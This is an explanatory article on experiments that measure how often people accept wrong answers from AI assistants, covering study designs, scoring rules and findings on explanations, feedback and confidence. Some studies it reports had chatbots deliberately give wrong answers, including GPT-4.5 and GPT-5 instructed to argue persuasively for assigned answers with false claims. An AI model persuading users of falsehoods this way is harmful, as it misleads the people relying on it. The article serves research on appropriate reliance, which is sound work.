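# Experiments on overreliance on AI assistants and decision aids

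## How an overreliance experiment works

Overreliance is accepting an AI output that is wrong. A student who copies a false date from a chatbot overrelies on it, and so does a physician who gives up a correct diagnosis because a program proposed another. Underreliance is rejecting an AI output that is right. Appropriate reliance means accepting the right outputs and rejecting the wrong ones. In experiments that measure these behaviours, researchers give people a task, show them answers from an AI, make sure some are wrong, and count how often people accept the AI's answers.

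Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, ran trials of this kind with 400 American crowdworkers. The participant reads a hard five-option logic question from the Law School Admission Test and picks an answer. She then sees advice from GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, which recommends an option and argues for it in two to four sentences, and she answers again. Suppose the right answer is B, she chose B, and the advice argues for D. If she switches to D, she has accepted an AI error, while staying with B is an override, meaning a final decision that departs from the AI's output.

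Bo and colleagues knew that D was wrong because they had the test's answer key and had generated the advice beforehand, with a right and a wrong version for each question. A random draw determined which version each participant got. Participants earned a bonus for right answers both before and after the advice, but it was at most 26 cents on top of a base payment of $1.28.

### Where the wrong answers come from

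A planted error is a wrong AI output that the experimenters wrote, selected or provoked so that they know where the errors are. Otherwise they would have to wait for the system to fail, and a good system may fail too rarely to provide enough errors to study.

*Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) used errors that a working model had really made. The researchers trained a classifier (a support vector machine, an older and much simpler kind of model than a chatbot) to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones, and it was right 86% of the time. For each of their 200 participants, they drew 16 reviews to judge, eight that the classifier had got right and eight that it had got wrong. Participants therefore saw errors far more often than a user of the classifier normally would.

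Researchers usually express overreliance as a share of the trials in which the AI is wrong, so inflating the AI's error rate does not automatically raise measured overreliance. It may still change how people behave, since someone who notices three AI errors in sixteen reviews has reason to grow wary. Schemmer and colleagues gave participants no accuracy figure, and no feedback after two practice reviews, which limits this effect but does not remove it.

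Other teams replace the model with a simulated AI, whose answers the researchers script in advance. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) had people use a simulated AI to look for the exit of a maze. Scripting gives researchers full control over what each participant sees, but the scripted errors may differ from those of real systems in kind or in how plausible they look.

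An experiment can also use a live conversation, which is much closer to ordinary use than a single recommendation on a screen. In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) let 77 participants chat freely with GPT-4 while they solved a quiz, summarized an article and planned a trip. The researchers injected plausible misinformation into the model's replies and then checked whether it appeared in the work participants handed in. But they also told participants to work with the chatbot and set time limits under which people would need its help. Both encourage people to accept its answers, so the experiment is better evidence about which participants accept errors than about how often people accept them in ordinary use.

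*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 peer-reviewed papers, most published between 2023 and 2025, that measured appropriate reliance by behaviour. Fifteen used a real AI and seven a simulated one. Twenty recruited lay people or crowdworkers, many of whom did tasks unrelated to their knowledge or interests.

### What the person would have answered alone

A participant who gives the AI's wrong answer might have given the same answer without the AI. To say that the AI misled anyone, the experimenter needs an estimate of what people answer without it. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) requires that decisions made with AI be compared with a baseline of human decisions that the AI has not influenced.

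One way to measure the effect of AI is to include a control group without it. In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) gave 404 people medical questions. Some answered with the help of a fictional search engine built on a language model, while others had no AI. The difference between the groups shows how the AI's answers affected people on average, but not which individuals changed their minds. Liu and colleagues instead had the same participants take quizzes both with and without a chatbot.

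The other way is a two-stage design, in which participants answer alone, see the AI's output, then answer again, as in the admission-test trial above. In a one-stage design, they see the output before giving any answer. The two-stage design has become the norm. Of the 22 papers that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used it or a longer sequence of steps, and four used a one-stage design (some papers used both).

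The choice between one and two stages also affects how participants behave. Bo and colleagues argue that one-stage trials can produce artificially high overreliance, because a crowdworker who gets the question and answer together has little reason to think about the question. They chose two stages to imitate a student who tries a problem before checking it with a chatbot. Some users do work this way, but many others ask the chatbot first. For them, having to give an initial answer they would not normally give makes them think and gives them a position to defend, so a two-stage experiment may well understate how often they accept errors. Neither design is neutral, and their overreliance rates are not directly comparable.

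### Four outcomes and two rates

Leave the first answer aside for a moment. The AI's output is right or wrong, and the person accepts or rejects it. Vasconcelos and colleagues sort the resulting cases this way:

| | Person accepts | Person rejects |
|---|---|---|
| AI output right | Appropriate reliance | Underreliance |
| AI output wrong | Overreliance | Appropriate reliance |

The overreliance rate is the share of wrong outputs that people accept, and the underreliance rate is the share of correct outputs that they reject. Both rates also apply to a reviewer who approves or blocks an AI agent's proposed actions, with approval counting as acceptance.

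Overreliance and underreliance need separate denominators because a single overall score can hide the problem. If an AI is right 90% of the time and a person accepts all its answers, her accuracy is 90%, her underreliance rate is zero, and her overreliance rate is 100%. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) defines two common summary measures that don't reveal this overreliance, because neither depends on whether the AI was right. The agreement fraction is the share of all decisions that match the AI's, and the switch fraction is the share of initial disagreements in which the person switches to the AI's answer.

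Overreliance is easier to see when the trials with wrong advice are counted separately. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) tested advice from an AI that combined several kinds of input. When the advice was wrong, people who saw it without an explanation corrected it in 40.0% of trials and ended on a wrong answer in the other 60%.

A participant can reject the AI's error without correcting it. With five options, she might turn down the AI's wrong answer, D, and choose C, which is also wrong. She did not overrely, because she did not accept the AI's error. With two options, as in the hotel reviews, anyone who rejects the wrong answer chooses the right one.

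### Scoring with the first answer

Schemmer and colleagues built their measures for the two-stage design. The measures include only the trials in which the AI could have changed a right answer into a wrong one or a wrong answer into a right one. Ten of the 22 papers that Raees and Papangelis reviewed use at least one of these measures.

Relative AI reliance concerns right advice. Among the trials in which the first answer was wrong and the advice was right, it is the share in which the person moves to the right answer:

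$$\text{relative AI reliance} = \frac{\text{wrong first answers corrected after right advice}}{\text{all wrong first answers followed by right advice}}$$

Relative self-reliance concerns wrong advice. Among the trials in which the first answer was right and the advice was wrong, it is the share in which the person keeps the right answer:

$$\text{relative self-reliance} = \frac{\text{right first answers kept against wrong advice}}{\text{all right first answers followed by wrong advice}}$$

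Relative self-reliance and relative AI reliance both run from 0 to 1, and one minus relative self-reliance is a two-stage overreliance rate. Describing a person's reliance requires both numbers, because someone who always ignores the AI scores a perfect 1 on relative self-reliance and 0 on relative AI reliance, while someone who always follows it scores the reverse.

An invented example shows how far the scoring rule can move the result. In 40 trials the AI is wrong, and the participants' answers fall out like this:

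| First answer | Trials | Final answer is the AI's error |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 25 | 10 |
| Wrong | 15 | 9 |
| Total | 40 | 19 |

A one-stage design records only final answers, so the experimenter counts 19 errors in 40 trials and reports overreliance of 47.5%. With the two-stage measure, she looks at the 25 trials in which the person's first answer was right. People switched to the AI's wrong answer in 10 of them, so she reports overreliance of 40% (relative self-reliance is 15/25, or 60%). The one-stage count is higher because it includes nine trials in which the person was wrong from the start and might have made the same error alone.

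Suppose the questions had five options, and that in four of those nine trials the person had picked the AI's wrong option before seeing it, while in the other five she switched to it from a different wrong option. Suppose also that the remaining six people with wrong first answers never chose the AI's option. In the first four trials, the person had already made the error before seeing the advice. In the other five, the AI changed the person's answer, but the answer was wrong both before and after. Schemmer and colleagues exclude all nine trials. Bo and colleagues exclude only trials in which the first answer already matched the advice, and they count a switch from one wrong option to another as overreliance. Their rule gives 15 out of 36, or 41.7%, in this example. A control group would allow a further correction. If people without AI choose the AI's wrong option on 10% of these questions,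 then about 37.5 points of the 47.5% can be attributed to the AI.

So the same forty trials yield 47.5%, 41.7% or 40%, and all three figures are correct. The gap grows as the questions get harder, because people's first answers are then wrong more often. In the admission-test task, first answers were right only 36.0% of the time, not far above the 20% expected from guessing.

Two-stage measures discard some trials. Schemmer and colleagues exclude those where the AI agrees with the person's first answer, because an observer cannot tell whether the person relied on the AI or on herself. But an AI that confirms a mistake may also stop the person from looking again. Raees and Papangelis compare the scoring schemes, which differ in how they treat these trials. Suppose the first answer, the advice and the final answer are all wrong. A scheme that considers only the end result counts this as overreliance,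 while Schemmer and colleagues' scheme leaves it out. A third scheme, used in two of the 22 papers, measures how far the technology dominates its user and counts the trial as "detrimental reliance".

### Following advice and telling it apart

The results of Schemmer and colleagues show why the two measures should be read together. In the group that got the classifier's verdict without any explanation, relative self-reliance was 71.87% and relative AI reliance was 29.59%. This means people switched to the AI's answer in about 28% of cases where they had been right and the AI was wrong, and in about 30% of cases where they had been wrong and the AI was right. People who were stubborn and could not tell good advice from bad would behave the same way. The researchers read the high self-reliance as a sign that people could tell when the advice was wrong, but the similar switching rates hardly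 support that.

Bo and colleagues divide the rate at which people rightly follow helpful advice by the rate at which they wrongly follow harmful advice. A ratio of 1 means that people follow both kinds of advice equally often, and a ratio above 1 means that they follow helpful advice more often. For the hotel reviews, the ratio was about 1.05.

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) makes the same separation formally. It defines reliance as the probability that a person follows the AI's recommendation, and treats the ability to distinguish one case from another separately. It therefore separates the loss caused by following the AI too often or too seldom overall from the loss caused by following it in the wrong cases. An interface change that makes people more reluctant to follow the AI will lower the overreliance rate but may not improve their judgment. A claim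 that a design "reduces overreliance" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how often people still followed correct advice.

Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, object to grading reliance by outcomes at all. They would rather call reliance appropriate when a person defers to whichever party is *expected* to do better. Suppose a person is right 60% of the time at some task and an AI 99.999% of the time. If she is unsure of an answer and defers to the AI, which turns out to be wrong, she has overrelied by the definition used here, even though deferring was plainly sensible. Similarly, two loan applications may look identical and get the same AI forecast, and then one borrower repays while the other defaults. Graded by outcomes, accepting the forecast was appropriate in one case and not in the other, though nobody could have told the two apart.

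The objection is a good reason not to blame participants, but a weaker reason to stop using overreliance to describe what they accept. An experimenter with an answer key can at least choose errors that a careful person could find. The flaw in an admission test argument can be found by reading the argument, but a fake hotel review may contain nothing that would show any reader it is fake. Schemmer and colleagues concede that people cannot detect errors that follow no pattern. An overreliance rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing whether participants could have spotted the errors.

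Good reliance also doesn't guarantee good performance. In another of Fok and Weld's examples, two people can tell perfectly when an AI is right, accept its answer then, and otherwise solve the problem themselves. The AI is right 10% of the time, and the two people working alone are right 80% and 50% of the time. With the AI they reach 82% and 55%. Both rely on the AI perfectly, so the gap between their results comes from their own skill. Measuring reliance is therefore separate from measuring whether a person with an AI outperforms either alone.

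### Answers that are not yes or no

Some tasks leave no clean line between accepting and rejecting. Bo and colleagues also asked their participants to estimate how many chickpeas or jellybeans were in a jar, and here a person can move part of the way towards the AI's number. Researchers describe the movement with the weight of advice:

$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{\text{final estimate} - \text{first estimate}}{\text{AI's estimate} - \text{first estimate}}$$

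Weight of advice measures how far a person moves from their first estimate towards the AI's. Someone who first says 300, hears 500 from the AI and ends on 400 has a weight of advice of 0.5. A value of 0 means that they ignored the AI, and 1 means that they adopted its number. To count reliance, the experimenter must pick a threshold, and the choice makes a large difference. People relied on the advice in 79.7% of trials when any movement towards it counted, 60.7% when only movement of more than half the distance counted, and 32.7% when only nearly complete adoption counted.

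### Why not just ask people whether they trust the AI

The field grew out of research on automation bias, the tendency to go along with an automated aid even when it is wrong. Engineers and psychologists were studying how operators misuse and neglect automated systems long before chatbots existed, and much of the field's vocabulary comes from a 2004 review by Lee and See on trust in automation. The two-stage trial comes instead from psychological research on how people take advice from other people.

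The field also inherited trust questionnaires from the automation literature. Trust is an attitude and reliance is a behavior, so a person can have either without the other. Schemmer and colleagues give the example of a customer who does not trust her bank adviser but follows his recommendation because it still looks like the best choice. A customer can also trust an adviser in general but decide that he is wrong this time.

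What people report about their reliance on AI is only loosely related to what they do. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) compared participants' ratings of how willing they were to rely on an AI system with how often they followed its advice. The correlation was 0.425, so the ratings accounted for about 18% of the variation in behaviour. Even if the correlation were perfect, the ratings could not measure overreliance, because following advice is overreliance only when the advice is wrong, and a general rating does not show which pieces of advice a person accepted.

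## What people do when the assistant is wrong

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave people seven puzzles from the Cognitive Reflection Test and randomly chose which ones a chatbot would answer correctly. Each puzzle invites a quick wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5 cents.

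In the first experiment, 359 people worked on the puzzles in a university laboratory. 121 worked alone, and 238 had GPT-4o on the same page and could choose whether to use it. Hidden instructions made the model give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, with a short rationale in both cases. Those with access opened the chat in slightly more than half of the trials. When they did, they followed right advice 92.7% of the time and wrong advice 79.8% of the time. People without the chatbot solved 45.8% of the puzzles, compared with 71.0% for people with access when it was set to be right and 31.5% when it was set to be wrong.

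The 79.8% overreliance rate overstates the harm that the chatbot caused. The chatbot's wrong answer was the one that the puzzle suggests, and people working alone got 54.2% of the puzzles wrong, so many of those who gave the chatbot's answer would have given it anyway. Wrong advice lowered accuracy by 14.3 points relative to the group without the chatbot, averaged over all trials, including those in which nobody opened the chat. If the chatbot had no effect when it stayed closed, the whole loss came from the 52.8% of trials in which people consulted it, where accuracy fell by about 27 points. So in roughly a quarter of the cases in which someone asked and got a wrong answer, they would have answered correctly without the chatbot. By the same calculation, right advice raised accuracy by about 46 points when people consulted the chatbot.

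Access to the chatbot also made people more confident. They rated their overall confidence at 77.0 out of 100, compared with 65.3 for people working alone, even though about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong. Participants who by chance received more wrong answers from it were not significantly less confident than the others.

Shaw and Nave define "cognitive surrender" as adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. Across their three experiments, when people consulted the chatbot and it was wrong, they gave its answer in 73.2% of trials, rejected it and answered correctly in 19.7%, and rejected it but still answered wrongly in 7.1%. Shaw and Nave count the whole 73.2% as surrender, but a final answer does not show how much scrutiny came before it. Their count would include someone who had reached the same wrong answer before asking the chatbot, or who examined its rationale and found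 it convincing. In the first experiment, people who trusted AI more followed wrong advice more often, and people who scored higher on a short intelligence test followed it less often.

Liu and colleagues, who planted misinformation in GPT-4's replies, came closer to observing scrutiny. They used a browser extension to log participants' clicks, scrolling, keypresses, copying, pasting and pauses, then grouped similar stretches of activity. Participants who let few planted errors into their work tended to read the task carefully at the start and to edit text after pasting it. Those who let in many tended to skip the initial reading, copy whole sections and keep going back to the chatbot's replies. Some of them did scrutinize the replies, hesitating and asking follow-up questions, but they put those questions to the chatbot itself and then adopted the misinformation anyway.

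These patterns are correlations. A participant who cared little about the task might both skim the instructions and accept the errors, in which case making her read the instructions might not help. The logs could still help detect overreliance while it happens, as the researchers hope.

### Answering instead of saying "I don't know"

Outside the laboratory, people can also decline to answer a question. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested whether a chatbot makes them less willing to do so. Across five experiments, they asked 3,132 people six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. Participants could decline to answer any question. Some worked without AI, and others could get an answer from StepFun's language model Step 3.5 Flash, which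 got these questions wrong almost every time.

In the first experiment (314 people), participants without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, while those who could consult it declined 6%. The live model had failed to respond to about a tenth of requests, so the researchers repeated the experiment with 310 new people, using prerecorded wrong answers instead. This time, participants without AI declined 44% of the questions and those who could consult it declined 3%.

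The other three experiments also varied whether money was at stake. With stakes, participants earned 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining. The second and third experiments in the table below showed the AI's answer on request, and the fourth showed it automatically.

| Experiment | Stakes | Declined, no AI | Declined, AI | Correct, no AI | Correct, AI |
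|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (812 people) | No | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| 2 | Yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| 3 (843 people) | No | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| 3 | Yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| 4 (853 people) | No | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| 4 | Yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

Advice had much the same effect whether participants requested it or received it unasked. Participants who had the choice and no money at stake requested it on more than five of the six questions, so the similarity is not very surprising.

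The fourth experiment also shows that most of the additional errors replaced refusals to answer. Without AI or stakes, people declined 35% of the questions, got 27% right and got 38% wrong. With the AI's answer on the screen, they got 92% wrong. Of the 54-point increase, 34 points replaced refusals and 20 replaced right answers. Forcing everyone to answer would have hidden the larger part of this change, because some of the people who declined would have guessed, mostly wrongly, even without AI.

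Only the second experiment measured confidence. Without stakes, average confidence was 29.6 out of 100 for people without AI and 75.9 for people with it, about two and a half times as high. With stakes, it was 37.7 and 73.5, or nearly double, so accounts of the paper that give different multiples may both be right. The rise is much larger than the 12 points that Shaw and Nave found. This is probably because people know when they have forgotten a detail in a film, but people who fall for a trick puzzle think they have solved it, so their confidence has far less room to grow.

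Marcoccia and colleagues chose questions that the model would fail, so their experiments show how people respond to errors but not how often people would encounter them. The researchers also put the questions to OpenAI's GPT-5.5, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash, all newer models. All three failed on the hardest question but were often right on the others.

The drop in refusals could still reflect sensible delegation to a tool that participants thought was reliable. The researchers reject this explanation because the advice was usually wrong, but participants did not know that the questions were traps and got no feedback afterwards that the answers were wrong. Someone whose own chatbot usually gets factual questions right has a fair reason to expect a right answer here too. Fok and Weld raised this difficulty about grading reliance by outcomes. To learn whether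 people are too ready to answer, an experiment would need to vary how often the AI is right and measure whether refusals vary with it. The researchers acknowledge that nobody has tested what happens when the advice is usually correct.

The grading may also have enlarged the drop in accuracy. One question asked what vehicle a character drives, and the researchers accepted "a car" as well as the full answer, a Toyota Aygo. In one recorded reply, the model named a Fiat 500. A participant would have scored a point by guessing "a car" but presumably not by copying that reply. This grading rule does not affect the drop in refusals.

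### Bonuses, deadlines and feedback

Stakes of 10 cents a question made people ask for the AI's advice less often. Requests fell from 5.44 to 4.93 out of six in the second experiment, and from 5.27 to 4.53 in the third, where a reminder of the payment accompanied every question. Stakes also raised accuracy among people with AI in all three experiments. In the fourth, it doubled from 7% to 14%. Participants in that experiment could not avoid seeing the advice, so some of them must have disregarded it. Stakes raised accuracy among people without AI in only one of the three experiments, which suggests that people with AI gained mostly by relying on it less rather than by trying harder in general.

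Where higher stakes increased refusals, they did so by similar amounts with and without AI, although Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted that AI would weaken the effect. People with AI still refused far less often than people without it.

People would have lost less money if they had refused more questions. Under this payment rule, answering makes sense only for someone who is more than 50% likely to be right. At the rates in the fourth experiment, people without AI lost less than a cent per question on average, and people with AI lost about six and a half cents. Their mistake was probably overconfidence rather than recklessness. In the second experiment, people with AI and money at stake reported an average confidence of 73.5, and anyone who really has a 73.5% chance of being right should answer. A larger penalty would not necessarily correct that overconfidence.

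Shaw and Nave combined payment with feedback in their third experiment, in which 450 people solved the puzzles online. One group received 20 cents and a ticket for a $20 lottery for each right answer, and learned after every puzzle whether they had been right. The other group received neither. Bonuses and feedback raised the override rate for wrong advice from 20.0% to 42.3%, and the share of right advice that people followed from 87.6% to 92.2%. This means the participants who received them were better at telling good advice from bad, not just more suspicious.

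They may have learned this from the puzzles rather than from the chatbot's record. People who are told "incorrect" after giving the obvious answer soon suspect that other obvious answers are wrong too. On the one puzzle that each participant attempted without AI, the group with bonuses and feedback got 64.2% right, against 42.4% in the other group. When the chatbot was set to be wrong, the two groups got 45.5% and 30.7% right. The group with bonuses and feedback thus scored about 19 percentage points lower with wrong advice than without AI, and the other group about 12 points lower. The difference between these drops may be due to chance, but there is no sign that bonuses and feedback, which raised unaided scores, reduced the harm from a faulty chatbot.

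Time pressure made people worse at solving the puzzles on their own, but it did not make them rely more on the chatbot. In the second experiment, 228 of the 485 people had 30 seconds for each puzzle and the rest had no limit. Those with the deadline opened the chatbot slightly less often, and they followed wrong advice in 72.3% of cases, compared with 74.6% for those without a limit. Their accuracy without AI was 32.6%, compared with 46.9%, and the few who rejected wrong advice were more likely than those without a limit to replace it with another wrong answer. Under the deadline, people who opened the chat at least twice solved 71.3% of the puzzles when the chatbot was set to be right and 12.1% when it was set to be wrong.

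### A record of errors

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested whether users stop believing an assistant that they keep catching in errors. They did not pay participants for accuracy. Participants answered 30 two-option questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic, and rated their confidence. They then discussed five of them with an adviser, for up to five minutes each, and answered again. The adviser was GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model, which the researchers had instructed to argue for an assigned answer as persuasively as it could, with false claims if necessary. Participants knew only that the adviser might not always be correct.

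In the first experiment, with 123 psychology students, the adviser was right in all, half or none of the first four conversations. After each conversation, participants learned the correct answer. On the fifth question, the adviser disagreed with every participant, and the researchers counted how many switched to its answer.

On the fifth question, 95% of participants switched to the adviser's answer if its previous four answers had been right, 80% if two had been right, and 61% if all four had been wrong. Participants had learned something from the adviser's mistakes, but a majority still followed it after it had misled them four times in a row. Anyone who had noticed that pattern could have chosen the other option. Participants switched partly because they were especially unsure about the fifth question, with an average confidence of 21%. The researchers calculated that about 40% would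 have switched by chance. The adviser was also right on half of these final questions, so not everyone who switched was accepting an error.

The second experiment repeated the procedure with 128 students but without the feedback. The adviser's record made almost no difference: 90% switched after four right answers, 88% after a mixed record and 89% after four wrong ones.

The third of the four experiments measures overreliance best. The last question that each of the 420 students discussed was the one they had answered correctly with the most confidence (95% on average), and on this question the adviser always argued for the wrong option. Everyone who switched gave up a right answer for a wrong one, so the share who switched is a two-stage overreliance rate. The researchers assigned feedback at random. They also gave half of the participants, instead of a conversation, a single line from "the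 LLM Assistant" that stated an answer without reasons.

| Share who gave up their right answer | After four right answers | After four wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation, with feedback | 67% | 21% |
| Conversation, no feedback | 38% | 48% |
| Hint, with feedback | 25% | 6% |
| Hint, no feedback | 19% | 16% |

Without feedback, neither row shows a reliable difference between a good record and a bad one (each cell has only 39 to 61 people). With feedback, the record had a large effect in both directions. People who had seen proof that the adviser was wrong resisted its next error, while those who had seen proof that it was right gave up a correct answer more often than people who had no feedback (67% against 38%). People learn from feedback how far to trust a source, but a source with a good record can still be wrong on the next question. For users of a mostly accurate assistant,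 feedback alone may make the rare error harder to resist.

Participants without feedback still noticed bad arguments to some extent. In the third experiment's early conversations, the adviser won 81% of disagreements when it argued for the truth and 48% when it argued for a falsehood. In the second experiment, students rated the consistently wrong adviser as mistaken more often than the consistently right one. But their doubts did not carry over to the next question. They may have attributed a weak argument to the topic rather than the adviser, and without confirmation that the adviser had been wrong, they had no firm reason to trust it less.

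Confidence gave people who were right some protection against wrong advice. Jones and colleagues pooled the disagreements in which the adviser's record could not affect whether it was right. They estimated that the adviser would persuade 82% of people who were right but only 50% confident, and 60% of those who were right and 90% confident. Confidence made much less difference among people who were wrong to begin with. In ordinary use, people often lack the protection of confident knowledge because they mostly ask about things they do not know well. They also get little or late feedback on those things.

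Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in the adviser starts high, without having to build up, and falls with evidence of error. Their claim that trust starts high is well supported, since GPT-5, the adviser in their fourth experiment, won 83% of disagreements in the first conversation. The claim that it does not have to build up is less certain. The adviser's success rate was 90% on final questions after a perfect record, compared with 74% on first questions where it was equally likely to be right. A good record therefore seems to add some trust, though this comparison was exploratory and a broader version was inconclusive.

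How language models are described to people can also affect how much they rely on wrong answers. Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions*, showed people short videos that presented the models as machines, tools or companions. In an experiment with 604 people, the machine video made viewers less likely to rely on logically inconsistent answers. But inconsistency gives readers a visible reason to doubt an answer. The planted errors in the other experiments were mostly fluent and coherent, so a general reminder that a machine wrote them may be less effective.

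### A human adviser in the chatbot's place

None of this shows that AI is the cause, because people might accept the same errors from a friend or a web page. Jones and colleagues included a human control in their fourth experiment. They recruited people online and paired some of them, with one advising the other under the same instructions as the model. Other participants talked to GPT-5. The researchers called both kinds of adviser "an advisor", and participants learned the correct answer after every question.

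Across all five conversations, participants ended on the answer that GPT-5 argued for in 83% of cases and on the human adviser's answer in 65%. These figures include conversations in which the participant agreed with the adviser from the start. The last question is a better test of persuasion because the adviser always disagreed with the participant. On that question, GPT-5 persuaded participants of a false answer 63% of the time, and human advisers did so 33% of the time. When the adviser argued for the true answer, the rates were 78% and 65%. Participants followed human advisers about twice as often when the advisers were right as when they were wrong, and the gap was much smaller for GPT-5. But the difference between the two gaps was not statistically significant, so the experiment does not establish that people are worse at detecting a model's falsehoods than a person's.

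A good record increased participants' reliance on GPT-5 much more than their reliance on human advisers. After four right answers, 90% of participants switched to GPT-5's answer on the last question, compared with 55% after a mixed record. For human advisers, the figures were 51% and 45%.

The label "AI" probably does not explain the model's advantage. Nearly everyone who talked to GPT-5 recognized it as an AI, but people who talked to a human did no better than chance at guessing whether their adviser was a human or an AI. Those who took the human for an AI were not significantly more likely to be persuaded. The arguments differed more, as GPT-5's messages were about four times as long as the humans' and used mathematics far more often. Human advisers sometimes made false statements even in support of true answers; one, for example, claimed that Mount Everest is less than a mile tall.

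The human advisers were strangers who often knew no more about the question than the person they were advising. A human with relevant expertise, such as a physics teacher, might have been as persuasive as GPT-5. Both kinds of adviser were also told to persuade, so the rates may not apply to an assistant that has simply made a mistake. Such an assistant may back down when its user objects, whereas GPT-5 never explicitly gave up its assigned answer in 702 conversations.

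The hints in the third experiment are closer to a static page of text. After seeing a hint, 17% of participants gave up a right answer, compared with 42% after a conversation, so most of the effect came from the conversation rather than from knowing that an AI had chosen an answer. But a web page usually gives reasons, and the hints gave none. Marcoccia and colleagues suspect that a chatbot carries a greater risk than a web search, because a search may turn up conflicting sources while a chatbot gives a single decisive answer. Their own experiments cannot test this because the participants without AI had nothing to consult, so the fall in refusals could be a response to AI or to any ready answer.

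## How explanations change the acceptance of wrong answers

In most experiments on whether explanations reduce overreliance, they made people more willing to accept whatever the AI answered, including its errors. Researchers had hoped that explanations would give users more to judge than the answer alone, so that a user who noticed a bad reason would suspect that the answer might be wrong too.

Researchers use the word "explanation" for three different things:

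- **Highlighted features** are the parts of the input that most influenced the model's output, such as the words in a review that pushed it towards "positive".
- **A written argument** gives reasons for the answer in sentences. It describes why the answer is supposed to be right, which need not be how the model arrived at it, and a language model can write one for a wrong answer too.
- **Evidence from outside the model**, such as a link or a passage from an encyclopedia, has a different author and can therefore contradict the model. It is a verification aid, meaning anything added to help a user test an AI output.

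Users often mistake a model's explanation for a description of its internal process. In a study of 16 people answering questions with ChatGPT, nine thought the reasons it gave were a fairly faithful account of how it had reached its answers (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025, *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*).

### Highlighted words and short arguments

Several early studies reported that explanations made people more accurate. But the AI in those studies was much more accurate than the people, so anything that led them to follow it more often would have raised their accuracy. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) removed this advantage by selecting test items on which the AI was about as accurate as people working alone. The AI was right on 84% of the beer and book reviews that participants labeled as positive or negative, and on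 65% of the law school admission questions. In pilot studies, people had scored 85% to 87% on the reviews and 67% on the admission questions.

The AI was RoBERTa, a small language model that predates the chatbot era. The researchers recruited 1,626 crowdworkers, but many failed the screening questions, leaving about 100 in each condition. Participants saw the AI's recommendation before answering (a one-stage design) and learned after each item whether they had been right. In the comparison condition, they saw the recommendation and the AI's confidence in it. The other conditions added explanations, which for the reviews were highlighted words. No automated method could yet produce reasonable explanations for the admission questions, so one of the researchers wrote arguments of at most two sentences. The researcher took the reasons for the right option from a test-preparation book and made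 up an argument for each wrong one.

On the beer reviews and the admission questions, explaining the recommended answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. These effects largely cancelled out, so overall accuracy was about the same as with the confidence score alone. The researchers tested only the overall accuracies for significance, so the evidence for the split between right and wrong recommendations is weaker, though the same pattern had appeared in their pilot study.

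On the book reviews, however, highlighting made people about 5% more accurate when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most of the AI's errors on these reviews were obvious to people, who then learned to discount the AI's advice. But elsewhere in the paper they describe the AI's errors on book reviews as overlapping more with people's own. That would make the errors harder to spot, so the improvement has no settled explanation.

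Bansal and colleagues asked participants how they had used the AI's information. Among the accounts they analysed from people who had seen explanations, 42% mentioned using the explanations, but only 5% mentioned using them for the purpose researchers intended, which was to check the AI's reasoning. Another 9% mentioned using them to skim the text faster.

Highlighting can also make people reject more recommendations without making them better at choosing which to reject. In an experiment described in Texas McCombs' *When Should Humans Override AI?*, people were 4.5 percentage points more likely to override the AI when the highlights showed gender rather than features relevant to the task. They suspected gender bias, but these overrides were no more accurate than the others.

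### A language model's reasons

After observing ChatGPT users, Kim and colleagues ran a preregistered experiment, fixing their analysis plan before collecting data. This experiment is separate from their 2024 experiment on medical questions. In August 2024, 308 American adults each answered eight factual questions with two options, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. Each question came with a response from "Theta", a fictional language model. The researchers had prepared the responses with ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, and the AI search engine Perplexity.

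Each response was right or wrong, with or without a one-paragraph explanation, and with or without three clickable sources. Each participant saw each of the eight combinations once, randomly matched to the questions. Participants got no feedback and did not know that half of the answers were wrong. The table shows how often their final answer matched Theta's.

| Response | Accepted when right | Accepted when wrong |
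|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Answer and sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Answer, explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Without sources, an explanation raised acceptance of right answers by 11.0 points and of wrong answers by 4.6 points. With sources, the increases were 6.5 points for right answers and 8.7 points for wrong answers.

Overreliance was high overall partly because the researchers chose questions that fewer than half of a pilot group had answered correctly, so most people would have given the wrong answer without any AI. This is also why participants accepted bare wrong answers more often than bare right ones. The differences between the rows are more informative than the levels.

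Participants could hardly tell a good explanation from a bad one. Without sources, they rated how well the response justified its answer at 5.52 out of 7 when the answer was right and 5.51 when it was wrong. Explanations also made them less likely to want to ask a follow-up question. When Theta gave a wrong answer without sources, 65.3% of participants wanted to ask one if they saw no explanation, compared with 27.6% if they saw an explanation.

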